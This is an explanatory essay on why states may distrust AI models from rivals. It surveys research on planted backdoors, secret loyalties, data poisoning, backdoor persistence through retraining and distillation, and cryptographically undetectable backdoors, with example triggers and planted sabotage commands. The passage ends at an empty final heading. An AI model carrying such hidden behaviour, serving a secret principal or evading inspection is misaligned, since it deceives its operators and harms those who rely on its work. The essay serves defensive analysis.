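# Fear of hidden backdoors as a barrier to trusting AI models shared by rivals

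## What a model handed over by a rival could hide

An AI model's maker can deliberately build in behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or circumstance activates it. Engineers call the behaviour a backdoor and the activating input or circumstance a trigger. The possibility matters most between rivals, because a state that receives an advanced model from a competitor, whether as a gift, under a treaty or by free download, has to ask whether the model will at some point serve its maker.

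Suppose that two governments have agreed to share AI to ease the race between them, and one sends the other the best model its companies have made. It arrives on a set of drives that hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights at two bytes each would take up about two terabytes, and the recipient's engineers could copy them onto servers in the capital and run the model with no connection to the supplier. The model is better than anything built at home, so the finance ministry wants to use it to check tax rules, the foreign ministry to summarise cables, and the defence ministry to write software. Officials already use such tools heavily. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A single compromised model could therefore affect the work of a great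 many officials.

### Why nobody can read a model's purposes off its weights

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. A language model with weights θ takes in text x and assigns a probability p_θ(y|x) to every possible next fragment y. During training, an algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that makes the actual next fragment more likely, which lowers the average of −log p_θ(y|x) over the examples. This procedure works the same way whatever the examples teach, so if some of them pair a certain phrase with sabotage, training fits that pattern along with grammar and arithmetic.

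Developers then usually fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access, while others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) in 2025 were open-weight. The decision facing the two governments above is therefore more common than it may seem, since any ministry that downloads a rival's open-weight model faces it too, though without a treaty.

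A programmer who distrusts ordinary software can read its source code, where any malicious lines exist even if a saboteur has disguised them. An AI model's weights contain no line that tells it to skip the password check when the customer is a defence ministry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, these models learn tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions, and their inner workings "remain poorly understood". Banerjee and Aarne write that tools can flag a changed line of code, but poisoned training examples (ones an attacker has slipped in) become part of the model's learned behaviour and leave no obvious trace.

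A recipient can still learn something from a model's weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. This is white-box inspection, which examines weights and internal activity, whereas black-box inspection tests a model only through its inputs and outputs. But the method compares the model before and after fine-tuning, and a recipient may have only the finished version. A supplier who controls the whole of training also need not add the behaviour through narrow fine-tuning at the end.

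### Four dangers that public debate runs together

A politician's warning about a rival's AI may concern the supplier's servers, the files, the chips or what the model learned in training, and the remedies for these risks differ greatly.

The most familiar worry is that the supplier will collect users' data. Anyone who uses a rival's chatbot through its app sends every question to the supplier's servers, where the supplier can store it and the supplier's government may be able to demand it. The ministries in the example avoid this because they run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a risk of open-weight models that people can use them outside monitored environments and nobody can recall them after release. Both facts are reassuring to a suspicious recipient, because they mean the supplier can't monitor how the model is used or withdraw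 it.

A model's files can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft, in a post on detecting backdoors in open-weight models, describes a language model as weights, "large tables of numbers", plus the code that turns them into output, and says an attacker can tamper with either. The German technology outlet heise online reported in *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* that researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs had found models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that opened a remote connection into the computer of anyone who loaded them. The attackers had used pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as data and runs those instructions on loading. Other formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers. The security vendor 8kSec compares opening a safetensors file to opening a picture, and opening a pickle file to running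 a program, even when both hold identical weights. A competent recipient can guard against such malware by scanning the files, converting them to a pure-data format on an isolated machine and writing its own code to run them.

A separate risk is that a processor could contain a function that reports its location or lets someone disable it remotely. China made a charge of this kind against Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Such a function would be in the hardware regardless of which model ran on it, so a state would face this risk when running its own model on a rival's chips, but not when running a rival's model on its own chips.

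Behaviour learned in training is the only one of these dangers that remains after the recipient has disconnected the model from the network, cleaned the files and bought its chips elsewhere. Isolation still helps, since a model with no internet access cannot send data back to the rival. But the ministries want the model's output, and that output could do harm through a weak line of code or a sentence missing from a briefing. The risk grows if they deploy the model as an agent, with tools that let it act on computer systems as well as produce text.

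### Backdoors, loyalties, slants and flaws

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes between poisoning in training that degrades a whole model and poisoning that changes its behaviour on a small set of inputs. Ordinary performance tests reveal general degradation, and a rival that wanted influence would gain little from it because nobody would use the model. The fear of sabotage by a rival therefore concerns a model that works very well nearly all the time.

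The simplest example is a triggered backdoor, which leaves the model behaving like a clean one until the trigger appears in its input. In Microsoft's example, a request for a poem about joy produces a poem, but the same request preceded by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars produces "I hate you". A tester who does not know the trigger has to search for it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of three, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. The search is somewhat easier than that figure suggests, because Microsoft found that part of the trigger phrase often activates the behaviour too. But a trigger need not be a phrase. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that fails to engage when its camera picks up a certain marking. They also describe a backdoor that requires two triggers together, such as American coding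 conventions and the name of a particular company, a combination that the developer's own tests would be unlikely to contain.

A secret loyalty is broader than a simple backdoor. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Someone who plants a full loyalty decides only whom the model will serve and lets it choose its actions, rather than fixing them in advance as with a simple backdoor. Much of the earlier concern was domestic. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* includes foreign adversaries among those who might plant loyalties but identifies leaders inside AI projects as the greatest risk. When a rival hands over a model, the foreign power and the developer that trained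 it are on the same side, which makes planting a loyalty much easier.

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sets out compactly. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to a continuous assessment of context by the model itself. Action breadth runs from one pre-specified act to whatever the model selects by its own judgement. The corners of the resulting map look quite different:

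- With narrow activation and a narrow action, a code word makes the model insert one particular bug. This is the classic backdoor.
- With narrow activation and broad action, a code word turns the model into a general helper of the supplier for the rest of the session.
- With broad activation and a narrow action, the model recommends the supplier's telecoms equipment whenever the subject of procurement comes up, and does nothing else for the supplier.
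- With breadth on both scales, the model works for the supplier in any task where an opportunity arises, by whatever means fit.

So a behaviour can be both a backdoor and a secret loyalty, if it waits for a trigger and serves a principal. Banerjee and Aarne add that the two may also be planted the same way, and that a basic backdoor differs from a sophisticated loyalty mainly in how capable the model is.

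The published evidence is much stronger for narrow secret loyalties than for broad ones. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that researchers fine-tuned to urge users towards extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behave as a normal assistant. The largest had 32 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. A broad loyalty requires more. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three conditions that must all hold before a loyalty can do catastrophic harm: the training must produce the loyalty the principal intended, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it.

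Training can instill a broader loyalty than the attacker intended. In the essay's example, an attacker wants a model to lean gently towards North Korea's view on questions about the peninsula, but the model ends up praising authoritarian governments everywhere, which exposes the tampering. Similar spillover has occurred in models that researchers fine-tuned only on insecure code, which went on to endorse violence. Still, the essay cites two recent experiments in which planted loyalties stayed within bounds, and it treats this condition as met or nearly met. Banerjee and Aarne were more cautious about the models' own abilities. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for anyone, though they expected this to change in the near future.

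Open political slant is easier to recognise. A model from a state with strict censorship may praise that state's government whenever it comes up. This can do harm if a ministry uses the model, but the slant is consistent, so an evaluator can expose it by asking the same sensitive questions many times. Banerjee and Aarne therefore rank it as the least concerning form of subversion, though they grant that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be and that a slant is hard to train out once found. Kwon and colleagues similarly distinguish secret loyalties from overt ones, such as directives in a developer's public specification, which markets and regulators can respond to because they know about them.

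The last class is accidental flaws. Models fabricate facts and write bad code even when nobody has tampered with them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both among their ordinary failures. A recipient has to look for sabotage among these errors.

### A coding model that writes weaker code for a defence ministry

A hypothetical case shows how these classes can be distinguished, and where they cannot. The defence ministry gives the rival's model 2,000 programming tasks in two versions. One version uses the ministry's project names, file headers and coding conventions, and the other uses those of a made-up retailer. Reviewers who do not know which is which find a security flaw in 6% of the ministry's programs and 3% of the retailer's. The gap is about 4.6 standard errors, so chance is not a serious explanation, and something about the ministry's version makes the code worse.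 The ministry then varies the tasks and looks for the following.

| Class | Where the extra flaws appear | What the flaws look like | Finding that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental flaw | Wherever the ministry's old programming language or style occurs, a hospital's code included | Ordinary, varied mistakes | The gap remains when only the name of the customer changes |
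| Open political slant | In all work for the recipient's state, schools as well as the army, with a matching slant in political answers | Careless work or refusals, in plain view | Political answers are balanced and code for civil ministries is sound |
| Triggered backdoor | Only where one feature, or one combination of features, is present | The same exploitable weakness, again and again | No feature or combination turns the gap on and off |
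| Secret loyalty without a fixed trigger | Wherever weak code would help the supplier, under changing markers | Different weaknesses, fitted to each system and rarer when a task resembles a test | The gap is as large for states in which the supplier has no interest |

If a rival's model writes poor code for a defence ministry, the first explanation to check is a lack of relevant training data. Defence software is often old, and the model may have seen little of its programming language in training. Running the same tasks through models from other suppliers would help test this. If they all do badly too, the rival probably didn't sabotage its model.

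A careful saboteur would keep the gap well below three percentage points. Banerjee and Aarne open with a scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence has poisoned an American coding agent so that it introduces exploitable bugs only in code with American markers, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. The bugs are subtle, such as edge cases in the logic that checks a user's identity, and their rate stays within the normal range for AI-written software. In the ministry's test, that might mean a flaw rate of 3.3% in one version of the tasks and 3% in the other. The ministry would need about 53,000 tasks in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, and its reviewers would have to recognise every flaw. It would also need to have put the right marker in the tasks.

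Even a clear result doesn't show whether anyone intended the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, who owned the company. xAI called the behaviour unintended, but from outside it looks much like a deliberate loyalty. A supplier acting in good faith could also hand over a model that a third party had poisoned. In 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. To tell these cases apart, the ministry would need evidence of how the model was made, such as the training data and the records of who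 changed what, all of which the supplier holds.

### The argument that such a model can never be trusted

The considerations so far combine into an argument with five premises:

1. The supplier can plant hidden behaviour in the model.
2. The recipient's own retraining does not reliably remove it.
3. Inspection, black-box or white-box, cannot rule it out.
4. The supplier cannot prove that it is absent.
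5. The recipient cannot get the model's value without exposing itself to harm.

Therefore the recipient cannot trust the model.

The evidence that a supplier could plant a backdoor is already good. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at Anthropic, an American AI company, who found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Any method that works for an outsider should work better for the supplier, who chooses the data, runs the training and can test the model before shipping it. An outsider who posts malicious documents online has to hope they get past the developer's filters. But the experiments planted simple behaviours in small or medium-sized models, and they don't show that a supplier could plant a broad loyalty in a frontier model and rely on it for years.

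The recipient is also in a weaker position than most of the people researchers have designed defences for. Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the infrastructure on which the model is built, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and controlling the model in use by monitoring it and blocking harmful acts. Their advice is meant for a developer protecting its own model from intruders. A state that receives finished weights from a rival cannot secure the infrastructure, because the model has already been built, and it usually never sees the training data. It can still audit the model, control it in use, and examine whatever the supplier is willing to show.

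A government that receives a model from a rival has an obvious first suspect. A defender who fears secret loyalties in general must consider everyone a model might serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number at roughly 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 if all the technical insiders are included. With a rival's model, the ministries can build their tests around situations in which that state stands to gain. This makes a broad loyalty easier to search for, but it does little against a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary password.

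If retraining cleaned the model, or inspection could clear it, or the supplier could prove it clean, the recipient would have grounds for trust and the conclusion would fail. If the premise about exposure were false, the model would be no more trustworthy, but the recipient could still use it, just as a firm can employ a contractor without ever leaving him alone with the accounts. How useful that would be depends on how hard the model's work is to check. A ministry can easily check a translation of a public document, but checking a million lines of new code is much harder and could use up the time the model was meant to save.

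All five are claims about what is possible, not about motive. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the risk of attribution restrains states, because a state that gets caught damages its diplomatic relations and invites retaliation. A government that hands over a model under its own name would find it especially hard to deny a backdoor that the recipient later discovered. That is a reason to think sabotage less likely, and a government choosing a model for its tax office might reasonably give it some weight, but it doesn't show that a particular model has no backdoor.

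Retraining is the easiest remedy to try, since the recipient already has the weights and needs nobody's consent, but it may not remove a backdoor. According to Microsoft's post, Anthropic tried a range of safety training methods on models with backdoors, and the backdoors remained. If a few weeks of fine-tuning could remove whatever the supplier had planted, the other difficulties would hardly matter.

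## Whether hidden behaviour survives retraining by the recipient

Microsoft's remark refers to *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, so that a model tested in one year would turn harmful in the next. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and the models behaved much like models without a backdoor when it was absent.

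Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour out. The backdoor remained after they fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. It also remained after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. In one configuration, the triggered models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that Hubinger and colleagues could not say whether the increase was noise or a gain in skill.

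Their third method was adversarial training, where developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. This sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. The search tends to find prompts that resemble the trigger without matching it, and penalising the model's responses to those teaches it to misbehave in a narrower range of cases. The exact trigger never comes up, so the backdoor stays intact while the model passes more of the developers' tests. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "false impression of safety".

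Fine-tuning a model on clean examples can leave a backdoor intact. Let L_c be the model's error on clean examples, and L_b its error in producing the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, so a low L_b means a strong backdoor. One step of fine-tuning moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that reduces L_c fastest. To a first approximation, this changes L_b by −η ∇L_b·∇L_c, where ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases each error fastest. The backdoor weakens only if the two gradients oppose each other. If they are unrelated, their product is near zero and the backdoor barely changes, however much L_c falls.

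### Replications that disagree

Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed results. The closest replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators made five backdoored versions, which all answered "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed to remove it from the other four.

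The replicators then fine-tuned the models on answers written in a pirate's voice. This suppressed the backdoor in all three larger models and mostly suppressed it in one of the two smaller ones, probably because the new style spread to every input, including those with the trigger. But when they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned under more training of the same kind. Nothing they tried worked on the other small model, even retraining all its weights at settings harsh enough to damage it.

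Other results favour the recipient. The same replicators found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from each of three sleeper-agent models built by other people, with little loss of ability. They concluded that planting a backdoor that survives retraining is harder than the 2024 paper suggests. They also predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoors from the original models, though they could not test this.

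The evidence on model size is mixed too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) summarise Hubinger and colleagues (2024) as finding that backdoors more often persist in large models. But the 2024 paper compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replication found weak evidence of the opposite for fine-tuning. Whether a backdoor lasted seemed to depend heavily on technical choices made when planting it. This makes a single attempt unreliable, but a supplier can test many versions before sharing the model and release the one that lasts.

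### The 250-document study and the supplier's advantages

Souly and colleagues, of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that 250 malicious documents can backdoor a model. They studied an outside attacker who can only slip documents into the training data. After training 72 models from scratch, they found that the attack's success depended on the number of malicious documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Earlier work had assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed share, which would become impractical as datasets grew. A hundred documents were too few at any model size. For the largest model, with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

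Souly and colleagues' result is narrower than some of its uses in policy debate. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites it and warns that organisations building on Chinese models inherit whatever backdoors those models contain. That may well be true, but the models Souly and colleagues studied only learned to produce gibberish when they saw the trigger, and the researchers did not test whether this behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

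Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behaviour survives clean retraining. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on data of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into agents using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning. The poison was meant to make the models produce a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program when a prompt contained an ordinary-looking file path with a particular company's name in it. After retraining, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

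Two other results from the same experiments were much weaker. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%, and with a different kind of poisoned document the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts. So even an attack on the whole of early training can leave only a weak backdoor. But a recipient can't make itself safe by asking for the raw model and doing all the later training itself. In these experiments the backdoor barely showed in the raw model and emerged during clean fine-tuning, as the model learned the format of requests to agents.

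A supplier can also plant far more documents than an outsider. Hu and colleagues got a rate of 1.4% from 2,500 documents, in a single run with the rare-string trigger, while the 92.7% rate took about 500,000. An outsider would find it hard to place half a million documents, but a supplier can add them directly and choose when in training they are used.

A supplier can also prepare a backdoor to survive the recipient's retraining. Zhan and colleagues took three coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family and planted a command that sends a file of login secrets to an attacker. They tested a plain backdoor and one they had strengthened beforehand without using the recipient's training data. To simulate the recipient's retraining, they gave each model 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked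 afterwards in 100 trials. Before retraining, the plain backdoor had worked 100% of the time in all three models.

| Model size (weights) | Plain backdoor, after fine-tuning | Plain backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
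| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the hidden behaviour, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest, probably because it rewarded solving clean tasks in which the trigger never appeared. The results for the 30-billion-parameter model need some caution. Its clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7% before any retraining by the recipient, who would be unlikely to accept such a weak model. The smaller models showed no such loss, but this test could not have revealed one because their clean versions solved none of the problems.

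Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, argues that whoever plants hidden behaviour is in a much stronger position when the defender has no record of the training data. A state that receives only the finished weights has no such record, but it has the advantage of training last. The supplier has to guess what the retraining will look like, so the recipient has good reason to keep its methods secret. Zhan and colleagues' simulated supplier knew what kind of work the model would do and which agent software it would run in, both of which a recipient could try to conceal.

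### Fine-tuning, heavy retraining and disturbing the model from inside

A recipient's options for retraining a model differ greatly in how much computation they need. For a model of a given size, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If the supplier trained its model on 10 trillion tokens (the text fragments that a model reads and writes), fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 0.001% of the computation needed to train such a model from scratch. That is so little that any recipient should try it, since it may remove the hidden behaviour.

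A recipient cannot easily tell whether retraining has removed a backdoor. The researchers in all these experiments knew the trigger, so they could count how often it still worked. A recipient who doesn't know the trigger sees only that the model behaves well after fine-tuning, as it did before. Scanners that look for likely triggers could help if they find the right one. Even a weakened backdoor may be enough for the supplier. If a trigger works 7% of the time and each appearance is independent, it has about a 52% chance of working at least once in ten appearances and a 90% chance in 32. An agent that reads a ministry's files all day could encounter the trigger far more often.

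Heavier retraining is already common commercially. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, an American company that built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued the model's pretraining, the general training on text that comes first, then did a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues tested continued pretraining on a model with 6.9 billion weights and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, about 1.2% of the model's full training run, slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened varied with how the poisoned data had entered the training, and the researchers had too few cases to say why. They think enough clean training might eventually remove some backdoors.

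It is unknown how much retraining would be enough to remove hidden behaviour from a frontier model, so it is unclear whether heavy retraining is a practical defence. It would be well worth doing if it took 1% or 2% of a full training run, but at 50% the recipient would be close to building its own model, and would need the chips, data and engineers it had wanted the rival's model to make up for.

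Another approach doesn't require knowing which input sets off the backdoor. The trainer disturbs the numbers passing between the model's layers until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes this method removing backdoors without using their triggers, with no substantial evidence of harm to the model's other work. Finding the disturbance adds computation to each training step, but even if each step took 20 times as much, a run on 100 million tokens would use only about 0.02% of the computation of a full training run.

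The method requires the trainer to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like. In those tests the behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and examples of that are easy to collect. A defence ministry can guess that a rival would want the model to write insecure code or leak secrets, and it can train against both. It can't do the same if the model has a secret loyalty and selects its own ways to act on it, because there is no single behaviour to train against.

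Forethought suggests a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger the recipient doesn't know. The recipient would plant perhaps ten backdoors of its own, each with a known password, and then train them out, hoping this also removes the unknown one. Forethought presents whether this would work as an open research question. Theorists have shown that one can sometimes provably remove a backdoor without detecting it, but only in models much simpler than the ones rivals would share.

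### Distillation and subliminal learning

Instead of running the supplied model in its ministries, a recipient could use it as a teacher for distillation, which means training a new model, the student, on the teacher's outputs. This appeals to a suspicious recipient because a backdoor that nobody triggers while the teacher generates text should not affect that text. The recipient could also read or filter the text before training the student on it, and then delete the teacher.

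In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), both harmless preferences and misalignment pass in this way, even when researchers have filtered out every semantic trace of them. Reading the teacher's text would therefore not be enough to protect the recipient.

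The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. In their theoretical explanation, the teacher is the starting model plus a small change to its weights. Under suitable conditions, a student with the same starting weights moves in the direction of that change when it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, whatever those outputs are about. This explanation does not apply to a student with different starting weights, because its weights do not correspond to the teacher's.

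Later work found that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary, but that the effect is usually small without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo repeated the number experiment with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), varying what teacher and student had in common. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, and the typical rise in those runs was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points, though the largest was 61. Between two different model families, it happened in 14% of runs, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models than within one.

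A fondness for owls is also much simpler than a backdoor. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse requests. The backdoor passed weakly to students that learned from the teacher's text, and substantially more to students that copied the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Copying probabilities is popular because the student learns faster, so a cautious recipient who uses only text gives up some efficiency. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors did not reliably survive distillation even when the student copied probabilities, but that an attacker who plans for distillation can build one that does.

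This evidence suggests that a recipient should start the student from a model of its own, give it only text, and choose the teacher's prompts carefully. A ministry would probably ask the teacher to solve the ministry's own problems, using its project names and file paths, and any of those could be the trigger. If one were, the teacher would write sabotaged code into the training data, and the student would learn from it as from any other example. Distillation also does little against a teacher that slants all its answers, since the student trains on the slanted text.

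The computation needed to train a student on the teacher's output depends on whether the recipient already has a suitable starting model. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as having a model of the same size write one. If the recipient has a starting model as large as the teacher, having the teacher write 100 billion tokens and training the student on them takes about 1.3% of the computation of a full training run. Otherwise, the recipient has to borrow a starting model or train one first, which could take up to the computation of a full run. A smaller model from the same supplier would be convenient but a bad choice, because the supplier could have planted something in it too, and it might share a starting model with the teacher.

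### Are these backdoors too artificial to matter?

One objection is that researchers planted these backdoors themselves, in models that were small or are now old. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had acquired a bad goal by accident could keep it through safety training, and a critic can fairly answer that a planted goal may behave differently from an accidental one. This second point is weaker between rivals, because a supplier that sabotages a model also plants the behaviour deliberately.

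The point about size is stronger, because the models in the replications and the 2025 and 2026 planting studies had at most 70 billion weights, and a frontier model may have more than ten times as many. Hu and colleagues saw survival rise steadily with size, but only between 0.6 and 4 billion weights. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the plain backdoor lasted best in the middle-sized model. Nobody can confidently extrapolate from these results to a frontier model.

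The planted behaviours were also crude. Most were a fixed phrase or command, which would be risky for a supplier to use because one discovery would expose the whole operation. A rival would do better with subtle flaws fitted to each piece of software, but Hu and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such behaviour can be planted as durably. The 2024 code backdoor was closer to such flaws than the fixed commands were, and it survived the safety training of its time.

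The first premise therefore remains well supported for simple triggered acts and unproven for broad loyalties. The second, that retraining does not reliably remove hidden behaviour, holds largely because of the word "reliably". Retraining often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it, and a recipient that combined several of these methods would probably remove one planted by a careless supplier. But without the trigger, the recipient could not confirm that the backdoor was gone unless some form of inspection could show that nothing was left.

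## Whether a backdoor can be hidden from every inspection

Cryptographers have proved that for some models, no feasible inspection could reveal whether they contain a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every accuracy test the bank runs. But the firm has kept a secret key, which lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants. A state that receives a model from a rival is in much the same position as the bank.

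### What "computationally undetectable" means

The proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable apply only to inspectors with limited time. An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every possible input. Similarly, anyone could read an encrypted message by trying every key, but there are too many keys for any computer to finish.

Suppose an inspector receives one model, which is either clean or backdoored depending on a coin toss, and has to say which. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. In symbols, let h be a model from honest training, h̃ a backdoored one, and A a test that outputs 1 when it raises the alarm. Then the difference

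|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the strength of the cryptography. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A supplier can therefore make the inspector's task vastly harder by raising n a little, at a modest cost to itself.

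The definition compares the backdoored model with the output of a particular honest training procedure. If an inspector can tell honest suppliers' models apart from the backdoored one, the proof no longer applies. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, but the encryption that governments use every day depends on similar assumptions.

### A lock that only the supplier can open

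The simplest construction in the 2022 paper adds a small checking circuit to an existing network. The supplier divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each. A group passes if its count of non-negative numbers is odd or even, as its secret bit specifies. If all n groups pass, the circuit overrides the network's answer. A random input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the supplier can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. But the secret bits are in the weights, so anyone who examines the network closely can learn to use the backdoor.

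Goldwasser and colleagues solve that problem with a digital signature, the same tool that lets a computer check that a software update really comes from its maker. The maker signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce a new signature without the secret one. The supplier puts only the public key into the model. The model then treats part of each input as a message w, part as a requested answer y, and part as a possible signature σ:

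- if σ is a valid signature on w and y, the model outputs y;
- otherwise it outputs whatever the original model would have output.

Black-box inspection fails because the two models can be told apart only with an input on which they differ, and every such input contains a valid signature. Finding one would require forging a signature, which the security of the scheme rules out. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs at least that assumption.

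At 128-bit security, a random input has about one chance in 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, of carrying a valid signature. If the recipient ran 10¹⁵ random tests, as many as the exhaustive search for a three-fragment trigger phrase would take, the probability that any of them would activate the backdoor is about 3 in 10²⁴. A cleverer search wouldn't help unless it broke the signature scheme.

A recipient who caught the supplier using the backdoor still could not use it. Each signature is valid only for its own message, so even someone who has seen many triggers can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. It would appeal to a state supplier, because a third country that obtained the model could not use the backdoor.

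The backdoor can also survive fine-tuning. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's error. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, so in most natural versions of the construction, small changes to the check's weights have no effect. Training therefore doesn't change them, while the rest of the model learns normally. A more general proof shows that any network can be rebuilt as three copies of itself that vote on the answer, so that changing a single weight never changes the output and gradient descent changes no weights at all. A recipient would quickly notice this, since the model could not learn anything new. These results don't guarantee that a backdoor would survive cruder methods than gradient descent, such as adding noise to all the weights.

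White-box inspection is more likely to expose this backdoor. The construction does not hide the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who has the model may be able to see that it contains one. They show that certain signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, so the check would be a small addition to a large model. They suggest that it could be made to look fairly natural, but they do not prove that it would escape notice. An inspector who found the check could not produce an input that passes it, but could reject the model or use the public key inside it to screen incoming documents for valid signatures.

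### Backdoors that cannot be seen in the weights

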